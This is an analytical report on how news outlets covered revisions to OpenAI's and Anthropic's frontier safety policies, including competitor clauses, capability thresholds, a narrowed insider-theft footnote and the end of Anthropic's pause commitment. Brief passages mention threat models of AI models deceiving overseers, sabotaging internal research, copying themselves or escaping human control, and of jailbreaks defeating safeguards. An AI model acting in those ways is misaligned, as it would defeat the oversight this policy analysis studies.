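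Later coverage in Fortune explained the High level more clearly by describing what it meant for a specific model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026), published that July, reported that OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. The article listed what the rating should trigger, including tighter security, safeguards against misuse after release, and protections against the model behaving deceptively during heavy internal use.

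### Anthropic's footnote of October 2024

Six months before OpenAI published its competitor clause, Anthropic included a similar one in version 2.0 of its RSP, in footnote 18 to the rule on how it changes the policy. Anthropic wrote that another developer might pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed "a serious risk for the world". In that case, Anthropic wrote, its own contribution to the risk would be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

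Anthropic set itself fewer limits than OpenAI later did. It could act when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, while OpenAI would have to confirm that a rival had already developed or released the dangerous system. Anthropic assumed that its own addition to the risk would be small, whereas OpenAI would have to assess the effect of its adjustment. Anthropic also did not promise to remain more careful than the rival, so the footnote alone would have allowed it to match the rival's safeguards or go below them.

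In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate that risk. OpenAI promised only to acknowledge that it was making an adjustment. Anthropic's version is more candid about the danger but limits the company less. Its promise to lobby for regulation also addresses the cause of the problem, because a law could also bind the careless rival.

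A reporter could easily have missed the footnote. Anthropic's change log for version 2.0 is more than a page long but does not mention it. In the log, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without "adequate safeguards", but in the footnote it described a case in which it could lower the safeguards it required. OpenAI put its clause in a section of its own and announced it in a blog post.

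Euronews put OpenAI's clause in a headline, and Fortune published a run of criticism of it. Those articles did not mention Anthropic's footnote, and neither did Axios or The Decoder, so readers could easily have thought that OpenAI was the first big developer to make its safeguards depend on its rivals. Anyone reading the framework could easily have found the comparison, because page 4 links to Anthropic's updated RSP in a note about the reports that both companies use.

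GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Anthropic later discussed this at greater length in an appendix on competitors in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Whether the clause invites a race to the bottom

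Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The rest of his statement was about companies racing to build AI that could replace people, and he did not discuss the terms of the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, addressed the clause more directly, saying that OpenAI was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

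Marcus was right that OpenAI's promises are not fixed, but OpenAI could have rewritten its rules in response to a careless rival even before section 4.3 existed. In that section, OpenAI at least said in advance that it would announce such a change and stay ahead of the rival on safety. Its stated reason for staying ahead was "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune quoted critics using that phrase but did not tell readers that OpenAI had used it too.

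The case for such an exception is strongest when the rival's model is freely available and just as capable. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the unprotected model, so strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and mostly hinder legitimate biologists. GovAI notes that measuring marginal risk is often appropriate because it shows how much a model increases risk. The case is much weaker if the rival's model is less capable or hard to get, or if the rival might soon withdraw it.

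Small additions can also accumulate. If one unprotected model brought the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1%, and each company that relaxed its safeguards in response added a tenth of a percentage point, ten such companies would double the chance, even though each could say its own addition was not meaningful. OpenAI's condition refers to the overall risk, but OpenAI would assess only its own adjustment, and the framework has no rule for counting companies that relaxed their safeguards earlier or might do so later.

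The promise to stay more protective does prevent one kind of race. Suppose a rival's safeguards rate 3 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8. OpenAI and any other company with the same rule could drop to 4, but they could not use the rule to drop below 3. They could still all end up close to the standard set by the least careful company.

Even that protection works only if companies can judge each other's safeguards accurately. One company may have better filters while another vets its customers more thoroughly, and each could sincerely believe it was the more careful one. Each could then lower its safeguards in response to the other. The duty to share information might expose a bad comparison, if OpenAI shared enough for outsiders to check it.

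Marcus and Tegmark could have made a stronger case from section 4.2, which none of the four outlets mentioned. Under that section, the Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. This includes rivals' dangerous models and the public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI may intend section 4.3 to govern any allowance for rivals, but it does not connect the two passages. Read on its own, section 4.2 would let the group count a rival's carelessness in favour of a release without OpenAI announcing this or showing that it was still more careful than the rival.

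## Anthropic from October 2024 to May 2025: new thresholds and an amended footnote

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025. It first rewrote most of the 2023 text, then added thresholds for more dangerous models and dropped a promise to plan ahead, and finally narrowed its protection against theft by its own employees. Anthropic disclosed all these changes in its change log. The press mostly reported the new thresholds, while a newsletter and a forum commenter pointed out the dropped promise and the narrower protection.

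### Version 2.0 and the lapses of the first year

In the 2023 policy, an AI Safety Level could mean a class of models or the protections those models needed. Anthropic kept only the second meaning in version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The new version described dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds, and matched each one with required safeguards. A model that could automate AI research, for example, would need better security against theft but not necessarily stricter filters on its answers.

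Version 2.0 had two thresholds. A model would reach the first if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would reach the second if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic put cyberattacks on a list of abilities to investigate further. It left out persuasion, which it considered "not yet sufficiently understood". OpenAI removed its persuasion category six months later.

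Anthropic also replaced several fixed rules with broader ones. The board had previously approved tests in advance, but staff now had to argue from the best available evidence that a model was still well short of each threshold. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them. In the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the announcement, one reader complained that employees would now "design and run" the tests "on the fly". Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified any tests either.

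Version 2.0 also loosened the testing schedule. Anthropic had promised a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model, and it now promised one after every six. A fourfold increase in effective compute would also trigger a round. Anthropic wrote that the three-month interval had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests.

On the web page for the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had fallen short of the old rules in four ways during the first year:

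| Lapse | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest tests three days late | Extended the interval from three months to six |
| It replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Reworded the ambiguous rule |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to show a sixfold safety margin | Dropped the fixed margin |

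Anthropic changed the rule in three of the four cases, and changed its testing only in response to the missing techniques. Its reason for the longer interval is plausible, since rushed tests can miss things, but finishing three days late does not clearly show that a team needs three more months.

Anthropic's most serious lapse was leaving some techniques out of its tests. These included letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and "best-of-N", in which testers take the best of several attempts. A model that completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five will probably look harmless if tested once, but it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. Anthropic recorded the problem in an internal report and thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but outsiders had no way to check that judgment.

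### How the press covered version 2.0

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) promised "a more flexible and nuanced approach" to risk, and several outlets repeated the description. ETCentric's *Anthropic Updates ‘Responsible Scaling’ to Minimize AI Risks* (2024) quoted it. Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* (2024) also called the approach more flexible, and added that Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to Address AI Risks* (2024) opened with the capability thresholds. "Flexible" was accurate, since Anthropic had removed several fixed numbers and procedures, but readers who had never seen those numbers and procedures would not know that the word meant the policy had been loosened.

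VentureBeat, a technology news site, was more enthusiastic, calling version 2.0 a "sweeping update." Digital Media Wire and others excerpted the article, and OODA Loop reused its headline, *Anthropic just made it harder for AI to go rogue*.

Version 2.0 was in some ways weaker than the 2023 policy on the risk of an AI "going rogue", or escaping human control. The 2023 policy had required stricter safeguards for a model with early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. Version 2.0 made this threshold a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically trigger the safeguards. Anthropic now believed that the abilities it had originally described were not dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards.

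*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical review on an online forum, found a related change. The old policy was about "containment", which covers both a model escaping and someone stealing it, while the new one was only about security. The reviewer conceded that this made little difference at ASL-3. The review also quoted the competitor footnote.

The text partly supports VentureBeat's headline. Anthropic expected that it would have to make a strong case about the risk of a model pursuing its own goals before using one that could automate research. But that was a plan for a future model, while the change to the replication threshold took effect immediately.

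Searches for coverage of version 2.0 found mainly trade and technology sites. None of the articles found opened with Anthropic's lapses or the longer testing interval. The lapses would have been easy to report, because Anthropic had listed them in plain English, using phrases like "3 days later" that a reporter could understand without a critic's help.

### Version 2.1 and the story about hidden devices

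Version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons. Anthropic defined such help as raising a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. The new threshold described a much more capable model than the existing weapons threshold, which concerned amateurs.

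Anthropic also split the AI research threshold in two. The lower threshold was the ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress in one year. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, so two years' growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). Anthropic reworded this threshold again in 2026.

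The split also changed the expected security. In version 2.0, Anthropic had required at least ASL-3 security for either ability and expected to need enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Version 2.1 kept that higher expectation only for dramatic acceleration. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher now needed ASL-3 security. For such a model, Anthropic also now required, rather than expected, a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. On its web page, Anthropic described the change as providing "additional detail".

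In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. In the last entry of the change log for version 2.1, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment because dangerous abilities do not arrive neatly grouped into levels. It would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. The summary on its web page mentioned the new commitment but not the old one.

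CNBC covered version 2.1 on the day it took effect, but its story mistakenly opened with a search for surveillance equipment that Anthropic had already announced in October 2024. Slashdot's *Anthropic Will Begin Sweeping Offices For Hidden Devices* preserves that opening. CNBC later corrected the story, and NBC Miami's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* contains the corrected text.

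The layout of Anthropic's web page probably caused the mistake. The page lists the newest entry first, so the short note on version 2.1 sits directly above the October entry, which runs to several pages and includes the office sweeps. A reporter could easily have taken the two for one announcement. The corrected story still attributes the sweeps to "an earlier version" of the policy, but version 2.0 does not mention them. Anthropic listed them on the web page among plans it called "non-binding".

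CNBC's account of the new thresholds was broadly accurate but hard to follow. It said Anthropic would respond if a model could "cause too much acceleration in scaling too quickly", which few general readers would recognise as AI speeding up the development of AI. MT Newswires' *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Updates AI Safety Policy With New Protections* (2025), a brief for investors published the next morning, used very similar wording. Neither article quoted anyone outside the company or mentioned the dropped promise. Searches for coverage of version 2.1 found little besides these two articles and copies of them.

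### Version 2.2 and the insider footnote

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model on their own computers, and Anthropic cannot take the copy back. Anthropic's filters and account bans do not apply to the copy, and with some further training the thief can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

The ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect model weights from most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed the footnote that explains which employees it means.

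In the old footnote, Anthropic promised to deal with "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. In the new footnote, it promised to deal with "basic" insider risk and excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or working for a state.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, regardless of technical skill. A new engineer who can ask for an hour on such a system therefore counts as sophisticated.

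| Possible thief | October 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to the systems, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who can request access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee with standing access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee working for a foreign state | Excluded if highly sophisticated | Excluded |
| Criminal gang or corporate spies from outside | Covered | Covered |

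The ASL-3 standard thus no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model, so Anthropic could now declare that it met the standard without showing that such protections worked. Anthropic did not say that it would stop guarding against these employees, and it committed to improving the protections as it prepared for higher security levels.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it worried about large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats all of a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. For the automated research threshold, it was mainly concerned about AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

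The argument about weapons is reasonable if the thief keeps the model private, but much weaker if the thief sells or publishes it, because then many people do get an unguarded model. Anthropic can't patch a stolen copy the way it can patch a jailbreak. A thief may also have no interest in weapons and just want to sell something valuable.

The point about few employees depends on a number that Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic also did not explain what counts as a system that "processes" weights, so the number could be a handful of specialists or most of the technical staff. It still promised to protect the weights against criminal gangs, but a gang may break in by taking over an employee's account. The gang is hard to stop if the security cannot withstand the employee whose account it is using.

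Anthropic's argument about automated research covers sabotage but leaves out what a thief could do with the model. A rival company or a hostile government could use it to speed up its own AI research. ASL-3 security also has to protect every model between the lower and higher research thresholds, and the models near the top of that range would be extremely valuable to steal.

The timing also looked bad, because eight days after changing the footnote, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic's security may not have met the old standard. In that case, the policy allowed it to use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, but it may have preferred to change the standard.

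A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic found the old footnote too vague when it first tried to apply it. The footnote did not define "most insider risk" or "highly sophisticated", and Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had started putting ASL-3 in place before any model needed it. This would explain why Anthropic added definitions in May, but not why the definitions excluded everyone with access. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what security Anthropic had in early May.

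### The week of Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Perrigo reported in the TIME exclusive *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 was the first Claude model released under ASL-3. In Anthropic's trials, novices trying to plan a biological weapon did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company did not know for certain that the model was dangerous, but "we can't rule it out". Under the policy, that uncertainty was enough to require ASL-3.

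Kaplan was the only person TIME quoted by name. He was also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, as the company had announced in October 2024, and so one of the two people who propose changes to the policy and decide whether the company has met it. TIME did not mention this. Perrigo warned readers that the policy was voluntary, that Anthropic judged its own compliance and that it could change the rules "at will", but did not mention that Anthropic had changed them the week before.

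Perrigo also wrote of the policy that "so far, Anthropic has kept to it". Anthropic had kept its main commitments, but seven months earlier it had published a list of its own lapses. Perrigo's description of the new security as protection against theft by "non-state actors" was also too broad, because the standard no longer covered one kind of non-state actor, a dishonest engineer acting alone who had access to the weights.

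The same day, Garrison Lovely published a more critical account, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, in his newsletter Obsolete. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and reported that the company had released an ASL-3 model without defining ASL-4.

A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed him to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the safety levels worked. After the article was published, Anthropic told him that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article, but replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations" (tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold) and that Anthropic had not published these.

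Both were partly right. By May 2025 Anthropic had described two abilities that would require ASL-4, which were helping state weapons programmes and dramatically accelerating AI progress. It had not set out the tests, and had put off describing most of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". The spokesperson's reference to October 2024 was incomplete, because in version 2.0 Anthropic still promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds and to test any ASL-3 model against them before release. It first announced that it was dropping the commitment on tests in version 2.1, in March 2025.

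Lovely also had to correct his account of how Anthropic disclosed the change. In his updated article, he says that the version-history page does not explicitly mention the dropped promise but links to a redline that discusses it. A reader commented that the change was in the change log at the end of version 2.1, and that Anthropic had replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider its thresholds. Anthropic stated the decision and its reasons in the policy itself, so "quietly" is accurate only as a description of the web page.

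Anthropic did not break the policy in force when it released Opus 4, and Lovely's carefully worded subtitle refers to requirements the company had "previously promised". A reader of the article suggested that Anthropic might not have broken the 2023 promise either, because it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. This defence is weak because the promise was useful for making Anthropic decide what the next danger would look like before it had a product to sell, and Anthropic was selling Opus 4 whether or not the model had reached the threshold.

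Lovely asked what a commitment is worth if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson answered that Anthropic has a defined process for changing the policy. That process may prevent careless changes, but it is internal and does not inform the public. Lovely suggested that Anthropic clearly flag any change important enough to need approval from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, the policy requires only consultation with the Trust, and requires it for every change, so this standard would not distinguish a major weakening of the policy from a minor correction.

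### Who noticed the footnote

Obsolete mentioned that Anthropic had updated the policy on 14 May, but not what it had changed. A reader raised the footnote in the comments on the copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. The reader wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its security requirements about a week ago" and linked to their own longer analysis. A reply called this "a more significant walkback" than the one in the article and linked to a post on Lovely's X account. The reader's analysis is the earliest outside criticism of the footnote that searches found.

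Searches for news about version 2.2 and the launch of Opus 4 found no report of the footnote in a large outlet, though they may have missed a brief mention. Coverage of the launch focused on the added protection. NBC DFW reported that Anthropic was taking the measures as a precaution. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* for the trade site TechRepublic, reported Anthropic's claim that the safeguards made the weights significantly harder to steal. That can be true even though Anthropic was promising less than the ASL-3 standard had required two weeks earlier, because Opus 4 was probably still better protected than earlier Claude models.

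Anthropic disclosed the change in a redline, a change log entry and a note on its web page that described a "minor revision" and summarised the old and new wording. It repeated the exclusion in a footnote to its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*. AI for Less Suffering, a third-party website, quotes that footnote as placing "sophisticated insider risk" outside the standard.

A general reporter could have found the change within minutes. It was much harder to judge whether the change was minor, because that depended on how many people had access to the weights, which even specialists outside Anthropic did not know. A reporter without special training could still have asked Anthropic for the number.

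## Anthropic in February 2026: the end of the commitment to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's best-known promise, to stop training more powerful models or hold back their release if its safeguards fell behind. TIME broke the story the same day, and other outlets drew on its interview, so general readers heard about the biggest change in the document. But the reports made the old promise sound firmer than it was, and they focused on one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping it, that its rivals would not stop either.

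### How the old promise worked

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, through more computing power or better methods.

Anthropic planned to catch a dangerous model while it was still in training. It would test for warning signs each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it set the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next.

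If a model triggered the warning tests before the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the result. If the tests had been too cautious, it could design new ones and resume training. Otherwise, training would wait until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

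By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had put more steps before a pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could first use a temporary substitute, such as storing the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. It would also stop training any other model that was at least as capable, until it had ASL-3 security. It could then resume training, even if the filters against misuse were not finished.

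Anthropic removed this procedure in version 3.0. It kept the ASL-3 protections it already had, so no model on sale that day became less safe. The promises it withdrew were about future models. Under version 2.2, for example, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would have needed security strong enough to stop a state from stealing it. Version 3.0 lists that level of security among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

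### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Anthropic did not give up every promise to delay. An appendix on competitors describes three situations and what the company would do in each.

| Situation | What Anthropic would do | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
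| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it can do so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, available to Anthropic at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

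The appendix makes no promise to delay in what may be the most likely situation, where several companies have such models and at least one of them is careless. The first two commitments apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so they don't bind it when it is unsure. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, called both the upsides and the downsides of these commitments "pretty low" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the new version.

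TIME reported that Anthropic would delay only if it judged that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This leaves out the second situation and understates the commitment in the first. Under the appendix, if Anthropic led the field, it would have to delay until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, so it would have to wait even if it didn't know whether a model was dangerous. In TIME's version, Anthropic would first have to conclude that the risk was significant.

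### The two new documents

Anthropic offered more openness in place of the commitment to pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. One goal is to build an internal system that attacks Anthropic's safeguards and finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Another is to keep central records of all important AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

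Anthropic describes these as "public goals" rather than hard commitments. It will publicly grade its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. Missing a goal would be embarrassing but would not prevent Anthropic from going ahead with its next model.

The Risk Reports cover the models Anthropic sells and some that it uses only internally. In them, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If Anthropic uses that small added risk to justify going ahead, it must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and the published version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. None of Anthropic's models met those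 conditions in February 2026, although the company was already running trial reviews.

### Was "never" a fair summary?

TIME saw the new policy for its exclusive and interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The article's only outside opinion came from Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft with Anthropic's permission. METR had worked out the basic idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, so Painter was well placed to judge the new one, but he was not fully independent.

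TIME wrote that Anthropic had promised in 2023 never to train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. "In advance" is accurate for security, which Anthropic had to have in place before training an ASL-3 model, but safeguards against misuse were not required until release.

"Guarantee" overstates Anthropic's earlier commitment. The 2023 policy called for security that made theft by criminals and terrorists "unlikely", and version 2.2 called for measures that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Meeting these standards, which Anthropic wrote itself, is easier than guaranteeing safety.

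"Never" is closer to the original. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that "we intend to avoid ever training a model" whose risks it wasn't prepared to handle. But it allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, the competitor footnote allowed a much broader exception. Anthropic's board could also change the policy at any time, as it did in February.

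TIME's sentence therefore overstates the rules, but it fairly summarizes how Anthropic had described them. Version 2.2 opens by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and puts the exception for competitors in a footnote on page 13. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prompted by the British government's work on AI safety, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy the company was adopting "unilaterally". Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Commenting on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* posted to LessWrong, a forum that covers AI safety, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as an explicit commitment to which the public should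 hold the company.

TIME's summary left out that Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. Adding a clause to say so would have made the summary accurate. It would also have made the story more interesting, because it raises the question of why Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exception.

Kaplan told TIME that the new version was not "any kind of U-turn", which is hard to accept when it is compared with Anthropic's position in 2023. In a footnote that year, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2026 it was arguing that its restraint would achieve little, or even do harm, if other companies did not hold back too. Anthropic had already made half of this change in an October 2024 footnote that hardly anyone reported.

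### How the story spread

Semafor, PC Gamer and Futurism all quoted Kaplan's statement in TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and credited the magazine. They differed in how much they took from Anthropic's own documents.

Semafor's brief of 25 February described the old policy as a "binary trigger" under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. "Certain" is even stronger than TIME's "guarantee". Semafor added that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. It also quoted "a board member" on the drawbacks of "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The closest published wording is "binding ourselves to the mast", from Karnofsky, who wrote as the employee in charge of the rewrite.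 Semafor may have been quoting someone else, or it may have got the speaker and the verb slightly wrong.

*Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, by Landymore in Futurism, relies more heavily on TIME. It quotes Kaplan three times from the interview. It also quotes the policy's main argument, that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", with the same breaks and cuts as in TIME. Both articles end the quotation with responsible developers losing their ability to do safety research, but the sentence in the policy continues "and advance the public benefit".

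But Landymore also quoted the phrase "anti-regulatory political climate" from Anthropic's announcement, and pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum over its military contract on the same day. He called Anthropic's reasoning a "spurious justification" and asked whether rivals' behaviour was any reason to stop leading by example. He clearly presented this as his own judgement, and the article quotes no outside expert.

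PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* draws more on the sources than the other two articles but makes more mistakes. It quotes the sentence about the weakest developers in full, including the part about public benefit, so its writer did not simply copy TIME. It also cites an older Anthropic statement that its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause, and presents this as the original commitment, although the 2023 policy explicitly says "we commit to pause".

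The article then says that Anthropic had replaced its references to pausing with softer language about "risk management" and "iterative deployment", but neither quoted phrase appears in version 3.0. PC Gamer also attributed a sentence from Anthropic's announcement to the policy document, and called the Frontier Safety Roadmap a "Frontier Safety Framework", which is the name of Google DeepMind's policy. These errors did little harm to the main point, but they suggest that the writer was working quickly through unfamiliar documents, as general reporters usually have to.

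Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, gave a more accurate account of the old promise. In a news excerpt on the institute's website, she said that under it Anthropic would stop building its tools if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them and ensure that they were safe. Her description is close to the 2023 wording and does not use the words "never" or "guarantee".

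### Why Anthropic said it had to change

The announcement gives three reasons, which Anthropic says together created a "structural challenge". The first is that its capability thresholds turned out to be unclear. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that their risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and the results were ambiguous too. By the time such a study is complete, more powerful models are already available.

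The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic also said that a company could not meet the highest requirements alone. As an example, it cited a report on protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, which calls its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, however, the next security standard in the old policy corresponded only to SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky thought even SL4 was out of reach in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without drastically slowing AI development,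 perhaps for years.

All three reasons rest on a collective action problem, in which each party's restraint is worthwhile only if the others show it too. If Anthropic stopped and less careful companies did not, the world would still get dangerous models, and Anthropic would have fewer resources for research and less influence over how others built theirs. This argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and Anthropic can offer evidence for that. It also assumes that a pause would not change what other companies do, which nobody has tested.

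Karnofsky put more weight on a problem inside the company. If staff were unsure whether a new model could help a state build biological weapons, answering "yes" under the old policy could have forced Anthropic to pause for years, while answering "not yet" would have let it continue. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below the thresholds, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. He expected the company to find it easier to be honest once the answer could no longer force a pause.

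This is a better argument than the one about rivals, because it explains how a strict promise could make a company less safe. But it also suggests that the promise had some influence at Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote in the same post that he did not believe any leading company would stop for long because of such a policy. If everyone at Anthropic had been sure of that, they would have felt much less pressure to avoid answering "yes". Some pressure remains under version 3.0, since a company selling a model still has good reason not to call it dangerous.

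His account of the timing also differs from the impression given by the press. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and he wrote that the poor prospects for regulation were not new. He saw the rewrite as "first and foremost" about correcting design flaws.

| Point | Semafor | PC Gamer | Futurism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would not stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lack of regulation | In part | No | Yes |
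| Unclear thresholds | No | No | No |
| Safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone | No | No | No |
| Pressure on Anthropic's own risk assessments | No | No | No |
| Earlier exception for careless rivals | No | No | No |
| Cases in which Anthropic would still delay | No | No | No |
| Roadmap and Risk Reports | No | Yes | No |

Anthropic's announcement included both the unclear thresholds and the safeguards that one company cannot achieve alone. Landymore quoted the second of the three reasons from a sentence that lists all of them. The competitor argument was probably more attractive because Kaplan had put it in everyday language and readers need no background to understand it.

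### The loss of a tripwire

Painter told TIME he worried about losing the old thresholds, which could halt development when a model reached a certain ability. He feared that without them there would be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Semafor, PC Gamer and Futurism used the TIME interview with Kaplan, and none mentioned Painter.

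Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 supports both Painter and Karnofsky. The weapons threshold worked as a tripwire for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, at least inside the company. Nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, and triggering the threshold had not persuaded governments to do much. Karnofsky concluded that a company might spend years in a "grey zone" where it can't show that its models are safe or convince others that they are dangerous. In his view, a company that paused at the start of that period would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

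He may be right about the politics of 2026, but Painter's concern was partly about Anthropic itself. Risk Reports published every few months will document a gradual rise in danger, perhaps very thoroughly, without setting a level at which anyone has to act. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it added a clarification about pausing in version 3.1 that April.

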